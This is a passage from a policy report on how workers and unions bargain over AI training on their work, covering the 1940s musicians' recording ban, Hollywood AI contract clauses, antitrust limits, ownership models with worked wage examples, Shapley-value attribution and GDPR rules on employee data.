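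Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that individual sellers have little bargaining power because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They want large groups of information producers to bargain through organisations they trust. They also want American regulators to state that such groups are legal, because the groups could otherwise face antitrust action.

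## What have unions negotiated over recordings and AI training?

American musicians bargained collectively over recordings long before AI. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represented almost every professional musician in the United States and Canada, ordered its members to stop making records. The ban lasted more than two years and ended with the record companies paying a fee on every record they sold. Unions in film, television, video games and journalism have since bargained over AI, with narrower results.

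### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

Musicians had already lost much of their work in cinemas and broadcasting to sound films and radio, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). Radio stations and juke boxes could now play records in place of live bands. The musicians on a record earned the same session fee however often it was played.

Leiter's 1953 history of the musicians' union, *The Musicians and Petrillo*, describes how the union compared its members with coal miners. The union argued that musicians who made records were "helping to displace themselves" because anyone can replay a record, whereas coal burns only once, so miners do not put themselves out of work by digging it.

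In February 1943 the union's president, James Petrillo, proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed. They had stockpiled recordings before the ban, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. They also recorded singers with vocal backing until Petrillo warned the singers to stop.

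Decca gave in first, in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another 14 months while Decca recorded almost all the new songs. When the violinist Jascha Heifetz signed with Decca, the two companies feared that other stars would follow, and they settled in November 1944. By then, Petrillo had turned down a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban.

About 600 companies eventually accepted the terms. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a \$2 record, so a 35-cent record that sold a million copies added \$2,500 to the fund. By the end of 1947, the companies had paid in more than \$4.5 million.

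The union spent nearly all of the money on almost 19,000 free concerts in schools, veterans' hospitals and other public places. In the first round, each local branch got \$10.43 per member to hire its own players, but the three largest got only \$2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. Under that limit, a branch with 10,000 members would have received \$62,150, or about \$6.20 per member.

### The law and the recorded musicians object

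Congress disliked companies paying a union directly. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required employers and unions to share control of such funds equally, and to spend the money only on employees of the companies that paid in. The musicians' fund met neither condition. Petrillo called a second recording ban, which lasted from 1 January 1948 until that December.

The solution was a new trust fund with an independent trustee. The companies chose the first trustee, and the Secretary of Labor would choose the successors. The trustee used the fund, which still exists, to pay for free public concerts, and musicians outside the union could play in them. The government's lawyers accepted the arrangement because the trustee did not represent the union.

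In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, five people's records lowered everyone's wage, and the other 995 had no claim to a fee. A common fund addresses this by paying people who were not recorded, but the money comes from a pool that the recorded people think they earned. Berliner (2016), in *Another Take on James Petrillo*, calls Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians, who lost about a third of a decade's recording work to the two bans and then saw the royalties go to others. He cites a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article that put the average payment from the fund at \$11.60.

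Berliner was a session player who later helped represent recording musicians, so he is not neutral. Leiter found that the stars who could not record during the first ban complained very little. But later events support Berliner. In 1958 a breakaway union of Los Angeles players replaced the AFM as bargaining agent for television musicians. To win them back in 1961, the AFM agreed that half the money due to the trust fund would go to the people who played on the records.

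### Replicas and training

AI companies can use a performance to build a digital replica of one person's voice or appearance, or they can mix it with thousands of others to train a general model. For the most part, unions have won control over replicas without winning any over training.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract it won, a studio may not force a writer to use AI, or treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material that reduces a writer's credit. The contract does not ban training AI on members' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that such training violates the contract or the law. The studios also agreed to meet with the guild at least twice a year to discuss how they use generative AI.

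The 2026 contract kept those terms and required studios to tell the guild about some licences. Under the WGA (2026) memorandum of agreement, a studio must give notice only if it licenses scripts to an unaffiliated company, for payment, "to train a public-facing commercially available GAI [generative AI] system" that will create new outputs. The guild may then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

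The clause does not require a studio to give notice when it trains its own model on the scripts or licenses them for another firm's internal tool. In its summary for members, the WGA (2026) describes the duty as also covering finished films and programmes based on the scripts. But the contract mentions only "literary material", and the WGA warns that the contract's wording prevails. A studio could therefore argue that selling finished episodes for training does not require notice.

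SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and other performers, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won its members control over their digital replicas. A studio that scans an actor must get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of the use, and must pay for the days the actor would have worked in person on that production. A studio that builds a replica from existing footage must also get consent and negotiate a fee, with no minimum. The contract did not give members a veto over AI training or set a rate for it.

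Video game performers were on strike for almost eleven months from July 2024. One obstacle to a settlement was protection for movement performers, such as stunt performers in motion-capture suits. The union objected that the companies wanted to protect only performances identifiable with a particular person, which would have excluded the performer behind a soldier or a zombie. The 2025 settlement requires consent and payment for replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company could continue work on a game using replicas of the strikers' voices.

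The actors' 2026 contract deals more directly with synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without copying any one person. Producers may use them only if they add "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's replica, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects this test, which an arbitrator can enforce, to limit synthetic performers to rare cases, but much depends on what arbitrators accept as value, including whether saving money counts. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, though fewer than a fifth of those eligible voted.

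| Agreement | Can a member refuse a replica? | Can a member refuse training? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Not covered | No, the guild reserved its legal claims | None for training |
| Writers, 2026 | Not covered | No, but studios must report some licences | Talks on payment, "if any" |
| Actors, 2023 | Yes | No | For replicas |
| Video game performers, 2025 | Yes, and can suspend consent in a strike | No general right | For replicas |
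| Actors, 2026 | Yes | None reported | For replicas |

The rule on synthetic performers is the most useful precedent for other workers, because a model trained on many lawyers' contract reviews can replace them without resembling any of them, just as a synthetic performer can replace actors. The actors' union has tried to limit how employers use such models rather than the data used to train them. But both unions signed four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, and the actors cannot strike over AI until 2030 (RedShark News, 2026).

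### The musicians return to the bargaining table

Session musicians now face the same question they faced in 1942, with AI companies in place of radio stations. Universal and Warner sued AI music generators for copying their recordings, then began licensing recordings to them. In June 2026 the AFM sued both record companies in New York, claiming a share for the musicians who played on the recordings.

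The case depends on a 1999 clause, which Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) explains. If a label uses a recording in a way the musicians' main contract does not cover, it has to pay the players as if it had called them back to record for that use, at the rate in whichever union agreement covers such work.

No union agreement covers AI training, so Warner told the court that the clause "has nothing to point to" and that the players are owed nothing. The union replied that the clause exists for uses that nobody foresaw. It added that people stream AI-generated music and use it in films, and that existing agreements set rates for both uses. If the labels win, payment terms that rely on existing rates will fail when a technology is new, which is when workers need them most.

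The AFM is also renegotiating its contract with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The old one expired in January 2026. At a rally in Times Square in March, musicians chanted "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" (Elsila, 2026, *Musicians Take On A.I*). On 20 October, the AFM launched a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid, ahead of talks due to resume on 3 November. Its demands include credit, payment for both AI use and the labels' licensing deals, and the right to approve or refuse the use of a performance in training (Labor Heritage Foundation, 2026, *‘Human Made, Human Paid’*).

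That would go further than what singers have agreed with the same companies. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA agreed with Warner, Sony, Universal and Disney's music group that a label must get a singer's consent, and pay, before releasing a recording that uses a replica of the singer's voice. A singer's voice is recognisable, and many American states protect it through the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that a label's copyright in a recording does not include that right. This is a good argument for a famous guitarist with a distinctive style, but a weaker one for the fourth violinist on a pop record, because listeners could not identify that player.

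### Newsrooms, call centres and a university

Outside entertainment, unions have mostly bargained over how employers use AI at work. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has a contract with Politico that requires 60 days' notice of certain new technology and human oversight of AI in newsgathering. In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken those terms when it launched AI-written summaries and reports. Few unions have enforced an AI clause in this way, but the clause does not cover training AI on the journalists' own articles.

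French journalists have come closer to a share of training revenue. French law entitles them to part of what publishers earn from certain rights in their articles, and Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its income from AI licences. That right gave the union something to negotiate over that American reporters lack.

Call centres have recorded their workers for decades, and some American telephone workers' contracts limit how managers may use the recordings in disciplinary cases. These limits do not stop a company from training a model on the same calls. Meta promised to use its employees' keystrokes only for training and not to judge performance, which also left the company free to train models on them.

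More than 6,100 University of Toronto staff came close to a strike in autumn 2026, mainly over job security. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the settlement included a letter of intent on AI, which recognises a need to protect employees' data and to have people review employment decisions. A union negotiator called it "the first point on the board". The letter does not bar the university from training a model on staff records, but the union can cite it in the next round of bargaining.

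### Why these unions could bargain

The musicians succeeded because the companies could not easily get new music elsewhere. Almost every professional player belonged to the AFM, and anyone who broke the ban faced expulsion, which meant losing most other work. British musicians blocked exports of records to the United States. The union later lost this control and the money that came with it. In 1951 Petrillo made television producers pay 5 percent of a programme's budget into the trust fund before they could hire musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80 percent of those programmes used recorded music from overseas.

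The record companies had plenty of old recordings, but they gave in because they needed new songs. AI developers are in a similar position if they need new examples of expert work, but in a much stronger one if the records they already have are enough.

Having few employers to bargain with also helped the unions. Six companies made most American records, and today the Hollywood studios negotiate through a single association, so one strike reaches all of them. A recognisable voice or face helped performers negotiate over replicas, because they can show that a company has copied their work, and audiences may care.

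Expert contractors have only one of these advantages, which is that a handful of developers buy most of their work. A developer may need very few of them and can easily replace anyone who refuses, and nobody could recognise a particular lawyer in a clause that a model had redrafted.

Short-term work is not the main obstacle to bargaining. The musicians of the 1940s also moved from one job to the next, and a middleman, or contractor, usually hired them for each one. Leiter describes how competition between contractors had once pushed pay down, much as experts on a long list of applicants compete today. The AFM overcame this by organising nearly everyone the contractors could hire.

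### The antitrust problem

The law also protected the AFM's recording ban. In 1942 the Justice Department sued to stop the ban as an illegal restraint of trade. The judge refused to block it because the case involved a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. American law exempts employees who bargain together from the antitrust rules that apply to businesses.

Independent contractors usually get no such exemption. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients for a government fee, refused new cases until the fee went up. The city raised it to \$35 an hour within weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices. If a group of lawyers agreed not to write rubrics for less than \$400 an hour, a court could well rule that they had done the same.

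Antitrust law does not always prevent independent contractors from acting together over pay. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the American Federation of Musicians set minimum prices for bandleaders who worked as independent contractors, because their prices affected the wages of the musicians they hired. In 2022 a federal appeals court protected a strike by jockeys in Puerto Rico, although they were contractors, because their dispute was over pay for their own labour. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission said it would generally not pursue contractors for organising over pay and conditions, but that policy does not bind courts or stop private lawsuits, and a later commission can withdraw it. It is also less clear whether these exceptions would protect people who jointly set a price for data they already own, since they would be selling a product instead of their labour.

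Studios own the copyright in the scripts they commission, and in return screenwriters are employees who can strike. Playwrights keep their copyright, but their guild cannot bargain with producers as a union can. Expert contractors sign over their rights as screenwriters do, but do not get the legal protection screenwriters have when they bargain collectively.

The European Union has a similar rule that treats self-employed people as businesses, which may not fix prices together. In 2014 its highest court made an exception in a case about stand-in musicians in Dutch orchestras. It held that a collective agreement may cover people who are self-employed in name but work like employees.

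The European Commission went further in guidelines from 2022. They allow people who work for themselves without employees to bargain collectively over their working conditions, including pay, in several situations:

- They earn at least half their work income from one client.
- They work side by side with the client's employees.
- They work through a digital labour platform.

The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements with much stronger clients, such as those with at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million. So an expert in Lisbon who grades answers through a platform could probably join others in asking for a minimum rate. But the guidelines do not oblige the platform to negotiate, and it could look for experts elsewhere.

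### How many people do these agreements cover?

*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 report by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours unions, credits collective bargaining with limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. It recommends that Congress make organising easier. Few American workers now have contracts with such protections. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, the NewsGuild about 27,000 and the WGA about 12,000. Together they make up roughly 0.12 percent of a labour force of 170 million.

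Other unions, such as those in hotels and telecoms, have technology clauses that would raise the total, but few of these clauses cover the use of workers' records to train a model. Unions represented about 11 percent of American employees in 2024. Even if every union contract gained a training clause, almost nine in ten employees would still have to negotiate alone, as would contractors, who aren't counted in the 11 percent figure.

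## Who should own the records, and how should the people recorded be paid?

Hardly any union contract covers AI training, so for most American workers the law's default decides who owns the records, and it favours the employer. Under the Copyright Act, an employer counts as the author of whatever an employee writes as part of the job unless the two expressly agree otherwise, so the lawyer's redrafted clause belongs to the firm. Courts also tend to find that an employee hired to solve a problem must hand over any patent on the solution.

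The log of the lawyer's clicks is a harder case. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) uses "captured capital" to mean data that employers take from workers under pressure and then use or sell. She argues that copyright and patent law reward a finished product, while a log records the process of making it. But even if copyright doesn't give the log to the firm, the lawyer doesn't necessarily own it. The firm already has the log, and few American laws would stop the firm from using it. Kim and Leavitt write in *Data Rights for Workers* that nearly all recent data protection laws leave workers out. California is an exception, and Ajunwa takes workers' right there to opt out of the sale of their data as a sign of ownership. But a firm that trains its own model may not need to sell the data.

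Ajunwa also draws on the philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they make with their labour. She concedes that the employer supplies the computer, but says the data would not exist without the worker. The data would not exist without the computer or the client either, so by the same argument the firm has a claim too. Ajunwa thinks Locke's approach falls short, because it would mean valuing each worker's labour separately when data is worth most in bulk. She therefore proposes, among other things, that workers at each firm elect a data council to bargain over how the firm collects and uses their data, whoever owns it.

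### The same records under four arrangements

Cullen and colleagues use their two-period theory to compare firm ownership with individual ownership, collective ownership and a ban on recording. In the earlier example, three workers each produce 100 and get half of the gain from a deal. Nobody hides anything, and the AI's quality is 0.2 times the sum of their records, or 60. Ownership matters because it determines what the firm can fall back on if talks fail.

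If the firm owns the records, it still has the whole AI when a worker leaves, and the second-period wage is 20, as before.

If each worker owns their own records, a worker who refuses a deal takes them out of the AI. The AI then has only the two colleagues' records and produces 40. The gain from a deal is 100 − 40 = 60, and the worker's wage is half of that, 30. This is still 20 less than without AI, because the colleagues' records give the firm a partial substitute for the worker. Each worker's sale lowers the other two workers' wages in the same way, and nobody has a reason to count their colleagues' losses when deciding whether to sell.

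If the workers own the records collectively and bargain as one group, the firm has neither workers nor AI when talks fail, so the gain from a deal is the whole output of 300. The group gets half of that, 150, or 50 each, the same as under a ban.

The comparison changes if the AI learns twice as well and produces 120 at each post. Under firm ownership, the wage is zero. Under individual ownership, an AI trained without one worker's records would produce 80. A deal with that worker raises output from 80 to 120 at their own post and from 100 to 120 at each of their two colleagues' posts. The total gain is 40 + 20 + 20 = 80, and the worker's wage is half of that, or 40. Under collective ownership, the group gets half of the total output of 360, or 60 each. A ban leaves the wage at 50, but total output is 60 lower than with the AI.

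The first-period wage changes as well. Applying the same bargaining formula to both periods, and counting them equally, gives these results:

| Who controls the records | Second-period wage, AI produces 60 | Total for both periods | Second-period wage, AI produces 120 | Total for both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 20 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Each worker | 30 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| All workers jointly | 50 | 100 | 60 | 110 |
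| Nobody, because of a ban | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

With the weaker AI, individual ownership changes the timing of pay but not the total. A firm pays 70 in the first period if it will keep the records and 60 if it must buy them later. With the stronger AI, individual owners do worse than they would under firm ownership. They accept a first-period wage of only 40, partly because they need the job to have records to sell later.

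These totals assume that workers know about the recording before they agree on a wage. Meta's employees, whose salaries predated the keystroke logger, had no chance to ask for the extra 20. The totals also assume that workers cannot hide what they know. If they can, individual ownership has an advantage, because a fuller record raises the worker's later wage, whereas under firm ownership it lowers that wage.

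Individual ownership is worth least to workers who know the same things. If the AI copies the best of three equal workers, its quality stays at 60 when one person withdraws their records, so the wage is 20, the same as under firm ownership. Cullen and colleagues prove that workers in this position can be worse off than with no AI, even if they have all the bargaining power. In the example, they would earn 40 in the second period instead of 100.

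Collective ownership also has a weakness, because a union at one firm controls only that firm's records. Suppose the firm can also buy a general model that produces 40 in each post. If talks fail, the firm gets 120 instead of nothing. The gain from a deal falls to 180, and each worker's wage to 30. To protect wages, the union would then also have to include the people who trained the general model.

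### What workers say they want

Workers prefer individual ownership. Cullen and colleagues described three policies to the survey participants who had watched the video about AI training. The share who liked individual ownership, a right to sell their own work data, is 64 percent in the 2025 draft's chart but about 70 percent in its text. Collective control and a ban on using work data to develop AI each had 46 percent support. Collective control met the most opposition, at 17 percent, compared with 7 percent for individual ownership. Most participants would not give up any pay for a policy they liked.

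The descriptions participants read covered who would decide and who would be paid, but left out that one worker's sale could lower colleagues' wages. Some participants might have changed their minds if they had known this. Others had good reasons to prefer individual control, since colleagues could stop someone from selling under collective control, and a person with rare skills may get a better deal alone.

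Half of the participants who saw the other video agreed that an employer who pays for the work should own its by-products, including recordings of how people do it, and only 14 percent disagreed. Many workers therefore accept employer ownership as the default, at least until they learn what the recordings can be used for. Strong disagreement rose from about 6 to 11 percent among people who had seen the video about training.

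### New rights over data and expertise

Supporters of "data as labour" want companies to pay for data as work instead of treating it as a free by-product. A summary of the proposal in The Living Library, a digest of governance research, suggests that competition, a data labour movement or regulation could counter the power of the companies that benefit from free data. Treating data as labour might also make it easier for contractors to bargain together without breaking antitrust law. The proposal fits contractors who write demonstrations better than employees whose computers log their activity, because an employer can argue that wages already cover the logs, which took no extra work.

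In a 2026 Brookings paper, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call for stronger legal protection against what they call "expertise theft". They point out that few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them, yet firms that train AI on their best staff ask for much the same thing. They also argue that firms tend to automate tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and may do so even when it lowers total output, because the owners' share grows. The AI that produces 60 is a simple example. It never does any work, but the firm would spend up to 90 to have it if the workers did not see it coming. Under collective ownership, the firm would gain nothing from that AI and would not build it.

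The paper supports workers' "ownership of their capabilities and creative output" but does not define the right. A right over records would be fairly clear. A right over the skill itself would affect other people, since a junior lawyer who learned from a senior colleague to cap liability at twelve months' fees might then need permission to do so. Copyright law has never protected methods, so Ajunwa's distinction between product and process prevents both the employer and the senior lawyer from claiming copyright in the senior lawyer's method. The economist Joshua Gans complains more broadly that the paper never makes clear what "pro-worker AI" means.

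Some legal scholars doubt that individual property rights would help. A post on the LPE Project, a blog about law and political economy, argues that individual workers are ill-equipped to manage such rights. The law professor Veena Dubal would instead make some personal data impossible to sell, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. That would stop colleagues from undercutting one another, but also prevent people willing to sell from earning a fee.

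Others want to keep the market and let sellers organise. Vincent and colleagues favour joint bargaining by the people who produce information, as described earlier. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) cites the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 as a precedent. That law let American farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of ownership, wants a similar exception for groups that negotiate with large AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks fail. The Trump administration's proposals for AI legislation also urge Congress to let rights holders negotiate together.

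Members would need to supervise such groups closely. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that collect and resell other people's data. Documented royalties to the creators rounded to zero. A bargaining group that starts out representing lawyers could also end up keeping most of their money.

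### A fee, a royalty or a share

The simplest change would be a higher fee at the time of recording. The expert gets the money at once and loses nothing if the model fails. Developers might benefit too. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* describes how low pay drives good annotators out of the market, which lowers the quality of the data and eventually of the models. But a developer that needs only five of 1,000 lawyers can pay those five generously without helping the other 995.

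A royalty pays the expert for as long as the record is in use. Under a 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, an AI voice company, actors who license a digital copy of their voice get extra pay based on how many lines a project uses. Nobody can count how often a contract-review model relies on one lawyer's demonstrations in the same way, so a developer would probably have to pay a share of revenue into a pool. If a legal model earns \$200 million a year and 5 percent goes to the 500 lawyers who trained it, each would get \$20,000 a year. If the pool also covered 50,000 people whose contracts and articles are in the training data, each person would get about \$200.

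Royalties can also slow the spread of useful tools. Suppose the developer owes \$2 for every contract its model reviews, and a small charity would pay only \$1 for a review. The charity goes without, although serving it would have cost almost nothing. Paying experts a share of profits avoids this problem because it gives the developer no reason to raise the price, but it leaves the developer a smaller return on its own investment. Licensing also has fixed costs, which favour wealthy companies with legal departments, according to a ProMarket article. If smaller developers drop out, experts will have even fewer buyers than they do now.

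A more ambitious idea is to give the people who supply data a stake in the model. In 2021 Anthropic's leaders discussed an internal memo proposing this, which later became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit over the company's use of books. According to RadicalxChange, the unknown author wanted to pay data producers a fraction of the profits and called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in the margin that things might eventually reach this point anyway, but only after much hatred and acrimony.

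No AI company has adopted the scheme. RadicalxChange argues that no company can afford to hand out ownership while its competitors train on the same material for free. That explains why developers have not shared ownership with people who write public web pages. It is less persuasive for commissioned demonstrations, which competitors cannot download. Developers may not need to offer experts more than an hourly rate.

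A stake in the model would also give workers a share of the capital, which owning records does not. Scott Timcke writes in *The Enclosure of the Mind* that "Capital is gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital." Lawyers who owned every record of their work would still have to sell to one of the few companies with the computers to use them.

A common fund could pay people who were never recorded, as the musicians' fund did. Ajunwa suggests that countries fund a guaranteed income for displaced workers worldwide by taxing companies that plan to automate. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would transfer half the equity in OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to a public fund. Vincent would tax developers on training data whose origin they cannot document. In one of his examples, a company that can show it fairly obtained half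 of its useful data cuts its taxable base from \$5 billion to \$2.5 billion, so the tax rewards it for buying licences.

A fund that pays everyone does little for the people who lose most. Even \$100 billion a year would come to about \$290 for each of 340 million Americans, while the lawyer in the earlier bargaining example lost \$25,000 a year. A fund for displaced workers could pay more per person, but its managers would have to decide which workers lost income because of AI.

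### Can anyone measure one person's contribution?

Royalties and stakes would be easier to defend if they reflected what each person's records were worth. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation. Imagine that people add their records to the training data one at a time, and note how much the model improves when a given person's records arrive. The Shapley value is the average of that improvement over every possible order of arrival. For person i out of n,

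φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the number of people in S, and V(S) is the value of a model trained on their records. The shares add up to the total value, and people whose records contribute equally get equal shares.

Suppose a firm uses the records of three equally good workers to build an AI that copies the best of them and is worth 60. A worker's Shapley value is the average amount their records add across all the orders in which the three workers' records could be added. The first worker's records add 60, and the other two workers' records add nothing. Each worker comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each one's Shapley value is 60 × 2/6 = 20. But the firm could lose any one worker's records and still have an AI worth 60.

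| How the AI learns from three equal workers | Loss if one worker's records are missing | Each worker's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| It adds up their records | 20 | 20 |
| It copies the best of them | 0 | 20 |
| It needs all three | 60 | 20 |

An employer bargaining with one person at a time bases its offer on what it would lose without that person, so in the middle row it would not voluntarily pay anyone their Shapley value. In the last row, each worker could threaten to destroy the whole AI, so their claims would total 180 for an AI worth 60. The Shapley value is therefore more useful to a union dividing money it has already won than to a worker bargaining alone.

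Calculating the exact value also requires training a separate model for every possible group, which means 8 models for three people and more than a million for twenty. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead estimates the value by adding people in 64 random orders, using small stand-in models in place of the real one. For twenty people, that takes at most 1,280 training runs. But in the example where the AI copies the best worker, an estimate from 64 orders would typically be off by three or four from the true value of 20.

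Influence estimates avoid retraining by using the finished model to calculate how its error on a test question would change if one training record counted slightly more. This takes less computation, but the result is closer to how much worse the model would do without that record than to the record's Shapley value, so people with similar records can all score near zero.

Both methods depend on what the test measures. If the developer tests its model only on software contracts, the colleague who specialises in pharmaceutical licences will seem to have contributed little. People can also inflate their Shapley value by submitting the same records under two names. In the example of the AI that copies the best worker, doing this turns three contributors into four, each with a value of 15, so the person collects 30 instead of 20.

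Paying people according to their contribution is easier when an AI agent consults a limited number of sources for a task than when a trained model blends everything it has learned. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, which estimates Shapley values to pay publishers when agents use their work. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), about AI-generated music, proposes choosing each musician's type of contract according to how accurately the platform can trace its output back to that musician's work. By the same reasoning, a lawyer whose clauses resemble everyone else's, and are therefore hard to trace, may be better off with a flat fee.

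Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, would set prices for whole categories of data. Developers already estimate how much additional data improves a model, which helps show how much of the model's value comes from data. They also choose how much of each kind of data to use, which indicates what each kind is worth to them. Suppose data accounts for 20 percent of the value of a \$500 million model, and legal demonstrations are allotted 2 percent of the data's share. The legal category would receive \$2 million, or \$4,000 each for 500 lawyers. The method does not determine whether careful lawyers should get more than careless ones.

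How the money is divided may matter less than it seems. Luo and colleagues compared equal shares with shares weighted by quality in a theoretical model of a marketplace that trains an AI on its sellers' pictures. Weighting moved money from the weaker seller to the stronger one, but left prices, sales and the sellers' total income unchanged. *Market Design for AI*, however, argues that even strong individual rights leave creators with too little incentive to make good work, because the buyer has so much market power. The problem is worst for the most original creators, and equal shares could do them real harm.

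### Who else made the skill?

Senior colleagues, the firm, and clients all contributed to the lawyer's skill by correcting early drafts, supplying templates, and paying for years of practice. If the lawyer and the firm are both indispensable to a record, the Shapley value gives each half of the record's value, and if the client is too, each gets a third. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, applies similar reasoning to developers, separating what they add to a model from the algorithms and data that others supplied. Joint production weakens the lawyer's and the employer's claims to the whole record equally.

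Novices and customers also benefit when expertise spreads. The support assistant trained on top agents' chats helped newcomers most, and top agents could have blocked it if they had held a veto. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves want to loosen licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools can do some of doctors' work, which could reduce what doctors earn from their expertise. Paying experts seems better than giving them a veto, because the tool can still spread. With the AI that produces 120, collective owners gain 10 each in the second period, and the firm also earns more than it would under a ban. But a union that controlled the records of a whole profession could charge so much that few employers would use the tool.

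Finally, the group has to divide the money, and some members may not want to join. In the earlier example of an AI that learns everything from one expert, the expert earns 130 over two periods when the firm owns the records, and each of the two colleagues earns 70. Collective ownership with equal shares gives everyone 100, so the colleagues would vote for it, but the expert would lose 30.

The three could still find a split that suits everyone. Together they earn 300 under collective ownership and 270 under firm ownership, so they could pay the expert 135 and each colleague 82.50. To agree on those figures, they would have to work out how much of the AI came from the expert, and the colleagues, who gain from a low estimate, would have two of the three votes.

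## What rules on consent and oversight exist, and would they work?

Dividing money according to each expert's contribution requires a record of who contributed what. A right to withdraw requires the same record, because an employer has to find a worker's corrections before it can delete them. Ekelhart and colleagues work out when an employer can still trace a worker's contribution, separate it from other people's and withdraw it. This depends mostly on how engineers built the system, long before anyone leaves or complains, so a court can order a deletion that engineers are unable to carry out.

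### What happens to one correction

Their example is a support agent who corrects an AI assistant's reply. The company logs both replies with the agent's name. A quality team approves the new reply as an exemplar, a sample answer that the assistant can look up in similar cases. Engineers also add the two replies, as a preference pair, to a dataset with other agents' pairs. They use the dataset to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, and build the adapter into the company's next assistant.

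| Stage | Can the company trace it to the agent? | Can it separate the agent's part? | Can it withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Yes, if the name stays attached | Yes | Yes, if it can find every copy |
| Exemplar | Yes, if it links back to the log | Partly, since it mixes the agent's judgement with company policy | Yes, but summaries of it may remain |
| Preference pair | Yes, if it links back to the log | Yes, as one item in a dataset | Yes, until training |
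| Tuned model | Only roughly | No | Only by retraining, or by deleting the whole adapter |
| Successor | Only with records that connect the two models | No | Deleting the original may change nothing |

Before training starts, the correction is an item in a file that an engineer can delete. Training spreads its effect across the adapter's parameters, so it can no longer be picked out and removed. The company can retrain without the agent's data, but this is expensive for a large model and requires a clean copy of the remaining data. It can also try unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Current methods can damage the model's other abilities and are hard to verify, and people can sometimes get around the adjustment. Ekelhart and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not a realistic way to delete one person's contribution from an ordinary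 company system.

Withdrawal is more feasible with adapters, which are small and fairly cheap to retrain. Suppose a company trained one on 10,000 pairs from 200 agents, and a departing agent supplied 50 of them. If the company had kept the pairs and a record of who supplied each one, it could train a new adapter on the other 9,950. This could protect the agent's privacy, but the new adapter would be almost as good a substitute for the agent. On the invented learning curve used earlier for contract review, removing half a percent of the records raises the share of missed clauses from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

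Limits on storage time have a similar weakness. If a company deletes its logs after ninety days but tunes a model on them in the second week, the deletion comes too late to affect the model.

Ekelhart and colleagues reason from the technical literature and did not inspect any company's systems. Meta said it could not look up one employee's data, which suggests that the problem can begin earlier than they describe, in the logs.

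### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. It covers an office worker in Munich whose employer logs her screen to train a model, and a lawyer there whom an online platform hires by the hour to write rubrics. The rubrics themselves are probably personal data too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they showed what the candidate knew.

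The office worker's employer could rarely rely on her consent, because European data protection authorities consider an employee's consent unlikely to be freely given. They accept it only where refusing has no bad consequences. Their guidelines give the example of a film crew in an office. Staff can validly agree to appear in the background if anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

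The employer would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in building its model instead. It would have to show that it needs the logs and that her interests do not outweigh its own. She could demand to know the purpose and who receives the data, and ask for a copy. She could also object, and the employer would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

She could also invoke the GDPR's limit on reusing data. A company that collected data for one purpose may generally use it for another only if the two are compatible, which depends partly on the consequences for the person. An employer that logged screens to catch intruders would struggle to show that training a model to do her job is compatible with that purpose. An employer that announces the training from the start avoids this problem.

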